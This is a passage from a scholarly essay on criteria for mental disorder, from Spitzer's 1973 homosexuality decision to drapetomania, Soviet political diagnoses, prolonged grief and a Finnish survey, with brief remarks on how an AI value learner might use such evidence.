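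They also think that psychiatry no longer needs the harm requirement to exclude homosexuality from the disorders, because current theories largely treat it as normal variation. Wakefield still thinks the evidence can't settle whether homosexuality involves a dysfunction. Either way, Spitzer couldn't appeal to any such agreement in 1973.

### The criterion of 1973

The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) reproduces a proposal that Spitzer wrote that June for the committee reconsidering the diagnosis of homosexuality. He began with points he thought hardly anyone could dispute. Experts disagreed about whether homosexuality was pathological. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation, functioned well and showed no other sign of mental illness. Many others were troubled by it, and experts disagreed about whether the trouble came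 from inner conflict or from social pressure they had absorbed.

Spitzer then proposed that a psychiatric disorder must either regularly cause distress or regularly come with some generalised impairment in social functioning. He said that every other disorder in the manual met this criterion, except perhaps some mild forms of other sexual deviations. Homosexuality did not meet it, because so many gay people were content and functioned well.

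The word "generalised" was essential because many psychiatrists regarded a gay man's lack of heterosexual functioning as an impairment in itself. Spitzer answered that if falling short of what society or the profession considers best were enough to count as a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, revolutionary behaviour, religious fanaticism, racism, male chauvinism and vegetarianism, which he defined as "unnatural avoidance of carnivorous behavior".

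This argument is one of the most useful in the debate because a psychiatrist could have used it in 1960 without a theory of what desire is for. He would only have needed to look for gay men who were happy and held down jobs. He could also have used it to show colleagues what else they would have to accept if they kept the diagnosis.

The criterion is much worse at excluding ordinary suffering. Widowhood and unemployment regularly cause distress, and because Spitzer did not require any failure inside the person, his criterion does not separate them from disorders. He was deciding what to remove from a list that psychiatrists had already drawn up, and a criterion can do that fairly well while being far too broad to create the list.

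The association replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by this, in conflict with it or wanted to change. A contented gay man no longer had a psychiatric disorder, but a man whose family and church had taught him to hate his desires did, and his psychiatrist could offer to help him accept them or change them. The diagnosis did not cover heterosexuals who were equally unhappy with their desires.

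The trustees approved the change in December 1973 by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions and four members absent, according to Time. The psychiatrist Charles Socarides, who organised a petition for a referendum, called it "the medical hoax of the century." In the 1974 referendum, by the APA Foundation's figures, 5,854 members supported the trustees, 3,810 opposed them and 367 abstained. About half the members didn't vote. The next printing of the manual still defined sexual deviations as including interests directed mainly at anything other than people of the opposite sex, with a footnote stating that the definition no longer fitted.

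Associations decide what to print by voting, and both sides took part in this vote, so it does not prove that politics had decided a scientific question, as opponents could claim. A better criticism is that Spitzer's facts could persuade only those who already agreed not to count the absence of heterosexual desire as an impairment. He came close to conceding this in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), where he wrote that the issue was "a value judgment about heterosexuality, rather than a factual dispute about homosexuality". By then the third edition had renamed the diagnosis "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which the 1987 revision dropped.

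### How the manuals treat disapproval

Harm stayed in the definition of mental disorder for the rest of the century. As Amoretti and Lalumera recount, the DSM editions of 1987 and 1994 tied every disorder to present distress, disability or a significantly greater risk of suffering. The DSM-5 of 2013 makes dysfunction the one essential requirement and says only that disorders are "usually associated" with distress or disability. It notes that many people with mild or moderate tics feel no distress and may not know they have them.

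Under the DSM-5, neither deviance nor a conflict mainly between a person and society is a disorder unless it results from a dysfunction. The ICD-10 had a shorter rule to the same effect. The ICD-11 defines mental disorder in nearly the same words as the DSM-5, so it also requires dysfunction.

Suppose a woman gives up her job to preach in the street. She loses her income, and her children, who are ashamed of her, ask a psychiatrist to treat her. Under the rule, neither their shame nor her poverty is enough for a diagnosis. The psychiatrist has to decide whether her preaching results from a dysfunction. If it began after a week without sleep, and she believes that the traffic lights are sending her messages, he has evidence of one besides the preaching. But if she has only been converted, the rule protects her only as long as he doesn't treat the preaching itself as evidence of dysfunction.

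The manual does not define dysfunction, so nothing in it prevents him from doing that. Aftab's *6 Suggestions for DSM-6*, in Psychiatry at the Margins, quotes an explanation from Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatrist who has worked on the manual since the 1980s. Kendler calls the idea "common-sensical" and says it means that some system in the person is not doing what it is supposed to do, such as giving her a roughly accurate picture of the world or keeping her anxiety roughly in proportion to real dangers.

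Common sense works well for Kendler's first example, because anyone can check whether the traffic lights are sending messages, whether or not they approve of the woman's religion. It works less well for grief, where Aftab thinks the norms for what is supposed to happen are "basically personal and sociocultural norms." It would have failed for sexual desire in 1960, when common sense held that men were supposed to desire women. The rule is meant to keep social disapproval out of diagnosis, but it depends on the phrase "supposed to," which psychiatrists can apply by consulting social norms.

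Petretto and colleagues found that several writers use "dysfunction" even more loosely, as interchangeable with impairment or disability. In that sense, a dissident whom no employer dares to hire has a dysfunction, and the rule does not protect him.

The published plans for the next DSM do not add a definition of dysfunction, according to a March 2026 summary in Psychiatry at the Margins. Aftab suggests that the association either say explicitly that it means the everyday notion, or drop the word and describe the manual's subject as the distress, impairment and harm to others that bring people to clinics. If the word were dropped, he would add "and Related Mental Health Problems" to the title, much as the ICD's full title includes "Related Health Problems". Dropping the word would be more honest, but it would also remove the manual's only barrier, though a weak one, between disorder and disapproved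 conduct.

The plans would give harm a larger role. One committee wants every diagnosis to include how well the person functions and how she rates her own quality of life. It separates the two because people with the same impairment can value their lives very differently. Another committee wants clinicians to record poverty, neighbourhood and social context, so a psychiatrist could note that a patient's family has thrown him out. It proposes using such facts to judge how much care a patient needs, but has not proposed using them to decide whether anything inside him has failed.

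The ICD's eleventh revision goes further for unusual sexual interests that involve only the person himself or consenting adults. His distress about such an interest doesn't count towards a disorder if it results simply from other people's rejection or his fear of it. To apply the rule, a clinician has to find out what causes the distress.

### Whether the harm would remain if nobody objected

*The Concept of Disease and its Implications for Psychiatry* (Kendell, 1975) makes a similar test central to its account of illness. Kendell was answering Szasz and others who held that mental illness is only conduct that alarms or offends people. He defined illness by biological disadvantage, meaning a shorter life or fewer children, and required that the disadvantage be intrinsic to the condition rather than a result of how others treat the person. He gave the example of someone with schizophrenia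 whom nobody has diagnosed and whose neighbours accept him. If he is still likely to die younger, his illness isn't a result of how other people treat him.

Kendell concluded that schizophrenia, manic depression, some sexual disorders and some kinds of drug dependence passed his test. He thought the evidence wasn't yet clear for neurotic illness and personality disorder. This was a brave admission for a psychiatrist, because these conditions made up much of the profession's work.

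In a letter to the journal that had published Kendell's paper (*Psychiatry and the Concept of Disease*, 1976), Skultans and Treacher objected that motorcyclists die younger than other people, so by Kendell's definition riding a motorcycle is a disease. Kendell could have answered by requiring the disadvantage to come from something inside the person. Skultans and Treacher's other objections are harder to answer. They called the accepted, undiagnosed man "speculation", and pointed out that deaths in asylums rose massively during the First World War, which they blamed on bad food and overcrowding.

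The asylum deaths show how hard the test is to apply. Several of the studies Kendell cited measured mortality among patients in mental hospitals. These patients had already been diagnosed, lost their freedom and eaten what the institution gave them, so their death rates reflect both the condition and how other people treated them.

The test also works with measures of harm other than Kendell's, which were early death and childlessness. Whatever makes a condition bad for the person, we can ask how much of that harm would remain if other people no longer objected to the condition. A man sacked for being gay would still have his job, while a man who won't eat because he believes his food is poisoned would go just as hungry.

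Wakefield objected that some undoubted disorders harm people through their dealings with others. His example was aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Aphasia is terrible mostly because the person can no longer talk to anyone. If the test counted only harm that a person would suffer without other people, aphasia would hardly seem harmful, and diagnosing it would look like a social judgment.

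The objection applies to a test that imagines away every social effect of a condition. The test should instead imagine away only hostility and contempt, and leave ordinary social life in place. If people stopped disapproving of aphasia, a woman with the condition would still be unable to tell a doctor where it hurt or follow her daughter's story, because she has lost an ability.

It's less clear how much help the imagined society should provide. Amoretti and Lalumera describe disability as a relation between a person and her surroundings. A child with dyslexia may struggle badly at a school without suitable teaching and do well at one that has it. If the imagined society includes every possible accommodation, almost any disorder could seem harmless. If it includes none, a wheelchair user's trouble with stairs seems to come entirely from his body, although a ramp would end it. The test works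 best when the available help stays fixed and only attitudes change.

Even then, the test gives awkward answers for conditions that mainly harm other people. Someone with kleptomania, a recurrent urge to steal, may be harmed mostly by arrest and disgrace. Amoretti and Lalumera observe that in such cases, and in antisocial personality disorder, the harm to the person comes largely from society, while the harm that matters to the diagnosis seems to fall on others. If nobody minded theft, a kleptomaniac who was untroubled by his urges would suffer no harm. The test would then imply that his diagnosis reflects only disapproval, even though the disapproval is reasonable. He may still have a disorder, but showing that would require finding a function that has failed.

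Disapproval also does lasting damage. A man who grew up hearing that his desires were filthy may hate himself at fifty, even in a town where nobody cares whom he loves. Removing the disapproval now wouldn't remove his distress. The test has to compare his life with the one he would have had if people had accepted him since childhood. Researchers can't observe that life, but they can look for people who share a trait and have faced different amounts of rejection.

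### The Mexican study

Robles, Fresán and colleagues (2016), in *Removing transgender identity from the classification of mental disorders*, carried out a study in Mexico City for the ICD's eleventh revision. They asked whether the distress and difficulty functioning that transgender people often experience came from being transgender or from how other people had treated them. The tenth revision and the DSM-5 both included conditions related to transgender identity among the mental disorders, partly because of this distress and difficulty.

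The researchers interviewed 250 transgender people aged 18 to 65, of whom 199 (80%) were transgender women, according to Health24 (2016). The participants were receiving care at a specialised clinic, according to GCP.Network, the website of the network that ran the ICD's field studies. They described the kind, frequency and severity of the distress they had felt as adolescents, how far it had interfered with their lives, and the social rejection and violence they had experienced in the same years.

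In a study led by Robles, distress and impairment were more strongly related to rejection and violence than to gender incongruence, the mismatch between a person's gender and the sex assigned at birth. Robles told Gizmodo, in *The Scientific Push To Declassify Transgender As A Mental Disorder*, that distress "may be the result of stigmatisation and maltreatment", and that other countries needed to confirm the finding. The Government of Mexico was less cautious and announced scientific evidence that being transgender is a condition and not a mental disease.

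Robles's wording is the better guide. Everyone in the study was transgender, so the researchers could compare people who had met with more or less rejection, but they couldn't compare transgender people with everybody else. This limits what even a very strong relationship can show. Suppose that out of 100 transgender adults, 60 had been rejected and 48 of those had been distressed, while 20 of the 40 who had been accepted had been distressed. The odds of distress are 48 to 12 in the first group and 20 to 20 in the second, so rejection multiplies the odds by four. Yet if nobody had been rejected, and all 100 had the accepted group's rate, 50 would still have been distressed. Whether that is a lot depends on how common such distress is among other teenagers. Kendell's question is about the distress that remains among people whom others accept, which the ratio doesn't measure.

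Unhappy adults may also remember more rejection, and these adults were recalling events from up to five decades earlier. Adolescents with a stronger sense of being in the wrong body may also have behaved in ways that drew more hostility. Some of their distress would then have come from the body, even though the distress rose and fell with the rejection.

Some studies suggest that transgender people's distress can come from the conflict between their body and their gender, and not only from other people's disapproval. *Descriptive Study of Transgender Youth Receiving Health Care* asked 24 young people at a gender clinic in southern Brazil about their distress. All of them reported intense distress that had lasted more than six months. Twenty-two attributed it to the conflict between their body and their gender, and two to stigma and prejudice. But of the eight who had stopped attending school,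 five blamed other people's reactions and three the conflict with their body. In *Life experiences leading to the choice of surgery*, based on interviews with people who had chosen genital surgery, participants still wanted the operation when family, friends and community accepted them.

These groups are small, and their members had sought medical help, which makes bodily distress more likely among them. People can also be wrong about the causes of their own feelings. But the Brazilian answers suggest applying the test to each harm separately. For example, other people's behaviour may explain most of a young person's absence from school but little of her distress at her body.

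Even if some of the distress would remain in an accepting society, that wouldn't show that the person has a mental disorder. Her mind might be working as well as anyone's while her body causes her pain, much as a man with a disfigured face can be unhappy without being mentally ill. The WHO's ICD-11 leaves room for this possibility. It moved gender incongruence out of the mental disorders and into a chapter on sexual health, and the diagnosis lets people obtain treatment without requiring distress or impairment. *Disorders related to sexuality and gender identity in the ICD-11* (Reed, Drescher and colleagues, 2016) had defended the proposed changes on grounds of scientific evidence, clinical practice and human rights. Its first author, Geoffrey Reed, also co-wrote the Mexican study, so that study was not an independent check on the proposal.

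According to a comment published with the Mexican study, as summarised by Medical Xpress (2016), the findings supported taking the category out of the mental disorders but did not show where in the ICD it belonged. The American manual instead keeps a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, which applies only when the incongruence comes with significant distress or impairment, so under its definition a contented transgender woman has no disorder. Spitzer used the same criterion in 1973, and a clinician who applies it still has to ask where the distress comes from.

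A value learner could apply the causal test without relying on the opinions of the people who labeled its data. It would need records of how people with the same trait fare in accepting and in hostile families, towns or countries. If they do about as well as other people wherever others leave them alone, the harm they suffer elsewhere gives the learner no reason to treat their desires as errors. This comparison would at least have been possible in 1960.

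Harm that persists even when other people accept the condition doesn't prove that it is a disorder. A widow's grief would hurt as much if everyone around her approved of it, and so would a man's disappointment at losing an election. Calling either one a disorder would still require evidence that something inside the person has failed.

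## Testing the criteria on past diagnoses

One way to test a criterion for disorder is to apply it to conditions whose status most people now agree on and count its false positives and false negatives. Cases it leaves undecided need to be counted separately, because otherwise a criterion could look accurate by classifying very few cases.

The table scores four criteria: Szasz's requirement of a bodily lesion, Boorse's comparison with typical function, Wakefield's harmful dysfunction, and Spitzer's 1973 rule that a disorder must involve regular distress or generalised impairment. The agreed answers are the ones most doctors would give today.

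| Condition | Agreed answer | Szasz | Boorse | Wakefield | Spitzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | disorder | not (false negative) | disorder | disorder | disorder |
| Atherosclerosis | disorder | disorder | disorder | disorder | no verdict |
| Trigeminal neuralgia | disorder | disorder | disorder | disorder | no verdict |
| Tooth decay | disorder | disorder | disorder | disorder | no verdict |
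| Running away from slavery | not | not | not | not | not |
| Political dissent | not | not | not | not | not |
| Ordinary grief | not | not | not | not | disorder (false positive) |
| Homosexuality | not | not | disorder (false positive) | not | not |
| **False negatives** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **False positives** | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **No verdict** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Szasz's test classifies trigeminal neuralgia correctly only because doctors have since found a physical cause for many cases. Before that discovery, it would have had two false negatives. Boorse's theory needs his special provisions for common diseases to classify atherosclerosis and tooth decay correctly. He would also deny that its classification of homosexuality is an error, since he doesn't think "pathological" means bad. Spitzer wrote his criterion for psychiatry, so it doesn't cover the three bodily diseases. It classifies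 four of the other five cases correctly, or four of all eight if the cases it doesn't cover count as failures.

Wakefield's column has no errors, but two of its verdicts are open to doubt. The verdict on homosexuality depends on today's view that it does a person no harm, because Wakefield thinks the evidence about dysfunction can't settle the matter. The verdict on schizophrenia assumes that some evolved mechanism has failed. Richters and Hinshaw (1999) argue in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry* that Wakefield overlooks how open and adaptable the brain's design is, and that intact mechanisms can produce conditions that everyone regards as major disorders. If this is true of some cases of schizophrenia, his analysis wrongly classifies them as non-disorders.

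The totals also count all errors equally. Szasz's test and Boorse's theory each produce one, but missing schizophrenia could leave a very ill man untreated, while calling a healthy man's desires pathological could lead to him losing his job or to a doctor trying to change him.

### Drapetomania

In May 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, published a report in the *New Orleans Medical and Surgical Journal* on diseases he thought were peculiar to Black people. The Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) describes the journal as a reputable scholarly publication. One of the diseases was drapetomania, which supposedly made slaves run away and which doctors were to recognise by that same behaviour. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, an extract that a Southern magazine printed the same year, Cartwright called it as much a disease of the mind as any other, and much easier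 to cure.

The diagnosis depended on Cartwright's claim that God had made Black people to be the "submissive knee-bender", a phrase he took from the Hebrew name Canaan. He held that a slave would be "spell-bound" and unable to run away if his master kept him in that position, fed him properly and protected him from abuse. He thought masters lost slaves either by treating them as equals or by being cruel to them. He advised masters to find out why slaves were sulky and put it right, but if there was no reason, he recommended whipping them to prevent escape.

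No escape could have refuted this theory, because if a slave fled from a kind master, Cartwright could say that the master had been too familiar. But his own text contains good evidence against it. He wrote that masters must demand awe and reverence from their slaves, or the slaves would despise them and leave. A disposition that has to be instilled by whipping is unlikely to be part of people's nature, and a reader could have made that objection in 1851.

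Some readers objected at the time. Altonen, in *The Diseases and Health of Slaves in 1850*, reproduces a follow-up paper in which Cartwright complained that critics saw his facts as "a farrago of nonsense". The editor who printed it had regretted that the original report cited so few authorities, and Cartwright now supplied a long list of European anatomists. He cited measurements that put the brains of Black people at about a ninth smaller than those of Europeans, and a remark by the French naturalist Georges Cuvier about the structure of their knees, which Cartwright thought agreed with the Bible. Two British writers, Robert Bentley Todd and James Cowles Prichard, had disputed the claims about brains, and Cartwright dismissed them as abolitionists. He said a Black person's brain should be darker than a white person's. When they cited three dissections in which it was not, he answered that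 disease makes tissue pale.

Cartwright's original report also described the disease dysaesthesia aethiopica, which overseers called "rascality". Slaves said to have it broke tools, cut up the crops while hoeing, slept by day and seemed not to feel punishment. Northern doctors blamed slavery for such behaviour, but Cartwright replied that free Black people suffered from the disease most. He also claimed that it always came with bodily lesions sufficient to explain the symptoms.

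Wakefield argues that Cartwright's diagnosis of drapetomania rested on a factual error. Human beings have no natural function of serving a master, so nothing has failed in a slave who runs away. Wakefield is right, and the error he identifies is a claim about human nature that can be checked against evidence. But Cartwright thought he had evidence for a natural disposition to submit. He believed that this disposition had failed in runaways and that running away was bad for them, so he would have concluded that drapetomania met Wakefield's criteria.

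### Sluggish schizophrenia

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with mental disorders for decades. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* describes the usual procedure from the late 1960s. The police arrested a dissident on a charge such as anti-Soviet agitation, and psychiatrists examined him, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. A court then held a perfunctory trial in his absence and sent him to a special psychiatric hospital indefinitely. The authorities didn't have to build a case, and the hospital could control him with drugs. For many years before 1986, human rights groups knew of 200 to 300 such prisoners at a time. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) puts the number of dissenters hospitalised by force in the thousands.

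The main diagnosis was sluggish schizophrenia, a supposedly mild and slow-moving form of the illness. The concept predated its political use. According to *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies*, research on mild schizophrenia began in Moscow in 1924, and Soviet psychiatrists assumed that a weak organic process, perhaps a toxic one, caused it. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's leading psychiatrist, later developed the concept. *By any Other Name …* considers it unlikely that he designed it to be used against healthy people, and suggests that in a state with independent courts and doctors it would have been just another classification. But in the Soviet Union, psychiatrists who refused to cooperate with the police and the KGB risked dismissal and prosecution.

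A broad concept of illness made it easy to classify opinions as symptoms. Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet dissident, was diagnosed with schizophrenia partly for his "reformist ideas". Kosenko and Steger (2023), in *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, recount that the West German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer examined the reasoning in his case and concluded that Grigorenko's views were not absurd, bizarre or egocentric, as a paranoid delusion would be. The British psychiatrist John Wing thought that, in such cases, what Soviet doctors called schizophrenia was closer to a personality disorder. He would not have diagnosed any disorder in someone whose only oddity was an elaborate alternative to Marxism.

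Outsiders found it hard to establish the facts while the Soviet authorities controlled access. In October 1973, thirteen Western participants in a schizophrenia conference visited the Serbsky Institute, where they read the records of six dissidents and watched one of them being examined. They drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda spread the story that they had confirmed the diagnoses.

The best evidence comes from February and March 1989, when the Soviet government let an American delegation interview patients the Americans had chosen. The delegation had 26 members, including 14 psychiatrists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*. The team interviewed 27 people, 15 still in hospital and 12 who had recently left. Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed 24 of the 27 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, according to the Los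 Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*.

The Americans found no mental disorder in five of the 15 hospital patients. *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990), an article on the delegation's report, reports that within a few months the authorities released four of the five and moved the other from a special hospital to an ordinary one. The delegation judged that the authorities had confined 11 of the 12 former patients for essentially political reasons. William Carpenter, part of a four-person team that interviewed people after their release, recalled in Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* that the team thought none of them had schizophrenia or any psychotic illness, though some had milder symptoms.

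These figures don't show that all 27 were healthy. The delegation did not clear the other ten hospital patients, and the Soviets complained in their reply that the Americans had believed whatever each patient told them. A person can also be both ill and a political prisoner. But Darrel Regier, the delegation's scientific director, said that a substantial number of those arrested for political activities had been diagnosed for symptoms such as "delusions of reformism", and were not confused or illogical. In one case the delegation's report described, "failure to adapt to society" meant that the patient couldn't live in it without getting arrested. In another, strong commitment to a single cause counted as a sign of psychopathy. In October 1989 the Soviet psychiatric society acknowledged that political conditions had led to the abuse of psychiatry.

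### What the doctors would have concluded

The first table uses what doctors know today. A criterion meant to correct doctors has to work with what they believed when they made the diagnosis, so the next table uses those beliefs instead, on the assumption that the doctors were sincere. It omits the rows for agreed disorders and ordinary grief, which would not change in any way that matters here.

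| Diagnosis and doctor | Szasz | Boorse | Wakefield | Spitzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drapetomania (Cartwright, 1851) | not | disorder | disorder | disorder |
| Dysaesthesia aethiopica (Cartwright, 1851) | disorder | disorder | disorder | disorder |
| Sluggish schizophrenia in a dissident (a Soviet psychiatrist, about 1970) | not | disorder | disorder | disorder |
| Homosexuality (an American psychiatrist, 1960) | not | disorder | disorder | disorder |
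| **False positives** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On Boorse's theory, Cartwright would have compared a runaway with other Black people of the same age and sex. Boorse thought that doctors might have to take race into account. Cartwright believed that submission was typical of Black people and kept them fed and safe, so he would have concluded that something in the runaway was working below normal. A critic could have answered that people of every race try to escape from captivity. Cartwright would have replied that a different race needs a different standard. Boorse's theory by itself would not have settled which comparison was right.

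Wakefield defines natural functions by natural selection, and Cartwright wrote eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. But Wakefield allows that people could recognise what eyes were for before they knew how eyes came to exist, and Cartwright thought he recognised what Black people were for in the same way. Wakefield also requires that a condition be harmful by the standards of the person's own culture. The slaves' standards might have ruled out the diagnosis, since many of them risked their lives for freedom. Cartwright would have applied the planters' standards, probably without noticing that he could have used the slaves' instead.

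A sincere Soviet psychiatrist would have believed that the dissident's judgment was impaired, and could have pointed to his arrest and lost career as harm. That harm also meets Spitzer's requirement of impairment if we ignore who caused it. An American psychiatrist in 1960 who knew gay men mainly as patients would have thought they were regularly unhappy.

Szasz's test does best because it requires the doctor to demonstrate a lesion. The Soviet psychiatrists assumed an organic process but had no lesion to show. Cartwright claimed no lesion for drapetomania, but he did claim one for rascality, so a doctor who trusted him would have accepted rascality as a disease. The test therefore protects people only when someone else also looks for the lesion.

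Defining disorder as dysfunction was supposed to restrain doctors who held false beliefs, so we can't defend the definition by saying that any test goes wrong when people rely on false beliefs to apply it. Annett (2023), in *The Concept of Mental Dysfunction*, notes that one aim of defining mental disorder was to prevent abuses like the diagnosis of fleeing slaves and political dissidents, which psychiatrists could get away with because nobody had agreed on what a disorder was. He doubts that the concept of dysfunction can prevent such abuses. Drawing on Kant, he argues that a function is an idea that investigators bring to the evidence, not something they observe. Even if that argument fails, a factual criterion does little to restrain doctors when their own beliefs are taken as the facts.

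A critic can still use a criterion to decide which claims to check, and some claims are much easier to check than others. In 1960, a critic using Spitzer's criterion would have looked for contented gay men, who were not hard to find. Von Baeyer could ask whether Grigorenko's opinions were absurd without first agreeing with them. A critic using Wakefield's analysis to refute Cartwright would have had to show that Black people had no inborn disposition to submit, when the best-known anatomists of the time seemed to agree with Cartwright.

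A simpler check, which needs no theory of function, is to remove the disapproved conduct from the evidence and see what remains. In drapetomania, little remains except some sulkiness. The American delegation in effect did this with the dissidents, and several showed no sign of illness once their politics were set aside. The check doesn't help when a doctor insists that a desire is itself the failure of function, as many did about homosexuality.

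Diagnostic criteria can't stop a doctor from deliberately misapplying them. Carpenter made this point about the Soviets, saying that they could have used any manual, including the DSM. As late as spring 1989, a local party boss had a timber worker forced into hospital for voicing "undesirable ideas" at a meeting of candidates, according to a Soviet newspaper report that a member of the delegation cited. A better definition of dysfunction would not have helped the worker, but an independent doctor or a defence lawyer might have.

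### Why a perfect score proves little

Wakefield's criterion classifies every case in the first table correctly, but he developed it partly by asking which conditions people call disorders and what those conditions have in common. He counted schizophrenia and heart disease as disorders from the start, and grief and political dissent as non-disorders. Boorse similarly set out to explain how physiological medicine uses the word "disease". A criterion should fit the cases that shaped it, so its success on them is weak evidence that it is correct.

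The problem becomes clearer if we score the same criteria against the answers most American psychiatrists would have given in 1960. The agreed column changes only in that homosexuality becomes a disorder. This removes Boorse's one error and gives his theory a perfect score. Wakefield's analysis also gets a perfect score when applied with the beliefs and cultural standards of 1960. Szasz's test does worse because it now appears to miss two disorders instead of one, although it is right that homosexuality is not a disorder. Ranking the criteria by score would therefore have favoured the two that agreed with the profession's mistake.

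Wakefield's analysis matches every entry in both columns, even though the columns contradict each other. This is possible because whether it classifies homosexuality as a disorder depends on what people believe about a disputed function and what their culture considers harmful. Its agreement with current opinion is therefore weak evidence that it could identify errors in that opinion.

Defenders can fairly reply that failing on an easy case still counts against a criterion, even if passing counts for little, since a criterion that didn't classify heart disease as a disorder would be useless. They can add that scientists often work out a rule on easy cases and then extend it to hard ones. People learned to recognise gold by its colour and weight before they knew what it was made of. Chemists later found out, and could then show that some yellow metal wasn't gold. Wakefield hopes evolutionary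 biology will help psychiatry in the same way.

The comparison with gold would be convincing if psychiatrists had something like a chemical assay, a way to detect a failed mechanism without first assuming that the person is disordered. They have one for perception, since anyone can check whether someone in the room is speaking. For grief and sexual desire, the usual evidence that a mechanism has failed is the behaviour that people are arguing about. Drapetomania was never a consensus diagnosis, since Cartwright's colleagues disputed his paper as soon as they heard it, so it is an easier test for a criterion than a mistaken view that nearly all experts share.

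A fairer test would use conditions that entered the manuals after the criterion was written. Wakefield published his analysis in 1992, thirty years before the American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to the DSM.

### Prolonged grief disorder

A woman whose husband died nine months ago still longs for him every day, has stopped seeing her friends and can't work. Her doctor may diagnose prolonged grief disorder under the ICD, which requires at least six months of such grief. The DSM requires twelve months for an adult, so she doesn't yet qualify under that manual. If she moves between countries that use different manuals, her diagnosis can change even though her condition hasn't.

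The published explanations of the twelve-month rule don't mention any evidence about when grief goes wrong, although the two manuals might disagree because the evidence is hard to interpret. Psychiatry at the Margins quotes two of these explanations. Zachar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that clinicians had not favoured the ICD's six-month period. Prigerson, who supported the diagnosis, told the *New York Times* that researchers were confident they could identify the disorder at six months, but that the association chose a year to avoid a public backlash. The DSM doesn't explain the threshold.

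Doctors in other fields also set thresholds on a continuous range, and they can often defend them. They treat blood pressure above a certain level because it predicts heart attacks and strokes, and they can debate whether a different level would prevent more of these. A threshold for grief could have a similar basis. Suppose that of 1,000 bereaved people, 100 are still grieving intensely after six months, and 60 of those will recover by the end of the year without help. A six-month rule would diagnose all 100. A twelve-month rule would leave out the 60 but make the other 40 wait another six months for a diagnosis, and perhaps for treatment. With real figures, and some idea of how much treatment helps and how much the label hurts, a committee could choose sensibly between the two rules.

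That would be a good way to decide whom to treat, but it would not show that anything had gone wrong inside the 40 people. They might just be the slowest to recover, as some people must be. The DSM requires a dysfunction for every disorder, yet Aftab, in Psychiatry at the Margins, found no one who clearly said what the dysfunction is in prolonged grief. He thinks prolonged grief involves a dysfunction in the everyday sense that the grieving isn't going as people expect.

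The four criteria do not help much in deciding whether prolonged grief is a disorder. By Szasz's test it is not one, because no one has found a lesion. Boorse's theory cannot be applied, because nobody has measured how well most people of the widow's age and sex grieve. By Spitzer's criterion prolonged grief is a disorder because it causes distress, but so is ordinary grief.

Wakefield's analysis rightly focuses on whether some mechanism that normally lets grief ease has stopped working, but it gives no verdict because nobody has described that mechanism. The passage of time alone can't settle the question, as Wakefield argued about another diagnosis.

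Evidence of a dysfunction would have to come from something other than the length of the grief. If the widow knew that her husband was dead but still waited for him to come home each evening, and was surprised each time he didn't, a psychiatrist could reasonably suspect that her mind was failing to take in his death. The DSM lists disbelief about the death among the symptoms of the disorder. But it requires only three of eight symptoms, so a woman who fully understands her loss can receive the same diagnosis for being intensely lonely, in great emotional pain and unable to find meaning in her life without him.

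## Measuring what people respond to when they call something a disorder or a mistake

Most people who call someone ill, irrational or out of his mind have never read a definition of disorder, and a value learner would take many of its labels from them. To find out what prompts these judgments, some researchers ask large samples of people about lists of conditions, and others change one detail in a story to see whether the judgment changes.

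### Twenty conditions in Finland

In June 2010 researchers posted a questionnaire to 6,200 people in Finland: 3,000 laypeople, 1,500 doctors, 1,500 nurses and all 200 members of parliament. *Public, health professional and legislator perspectives on the concept of psychiatric disease* (Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues, 2019) reports the answers about 20 conditions related to mental health. People rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each condition is a disease. The researchers received 3,259 usable responses, including 1,501 from laypeople but only 70 from psychiatrists and 55 from members of parliament.

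At least 75% of every group said that schizophrenia and autism are diseases, and at least 75% of every group said that grief and homosexuality are not. Majorities in every group also counted depression, anorexia, bulimia, panic disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and personality disorder as diseases. Majorities said that premature ejaculation, absence of sexual desire and transsexualism are not diseases. Opinion was most divided on alcoholism, drug addiction, gambling addiction, insomnia, social anxiety disorder and exhaustion from work.

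In 2010 the ICD still classified transsexualism as a mental disorder, yet most respondents in every group, including psychiatrists, said it was not a disease. Their answers therefore did not simply follow the official classification.

The agreement about grief and homosexuality is less informative than it looks, because the researchers did not define "disease" or ask for reasons. Finns who thought homosexuality harmless and Finns who thought it a sin could both have strongly disagreed that it is a disease. So a survey like this can show that people no longer call something a disease, but not that they no longer disapprove of it.

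Psychiatrists called more conditions diseases than any other group did. Each person's 20 answers, on a five-point scale, added up to a score between 20 and 100. Psychiatrists averaged 73.5, other doctors 68.8, nurses 67.2, members of parliament 64.5 and laypeople 63.0. The gap between psychiatrists and laypeople averaged about half a point per condition, but it varied widely from one condition to another. The share calling social anxiety disorder a disease was 45.5 percentage points higher among psychiatrists than among laypeople. The gap was 42.5 points for generalised anxiety disorder and about 38 for both gambling and drug addiction.

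Psychiatrists may be right about these conditions, since they meet people whose anxiety has ruined their lives, while a layperson who reads "social anxiety" may think of a shy cousin. Or psychiatrists may have learned to see their field's categories as diseases. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it gives no reason to trust one group's labels over the other's. In the University of Helsinki's *Where to draw the line between mental health and illness?*, Tikkinen adds that society's attitude to people with addictions depends largely on whether it sees addiction as an illness or a life choice. A value learner would discount a drinker's choices on the first view and respect them on the second.

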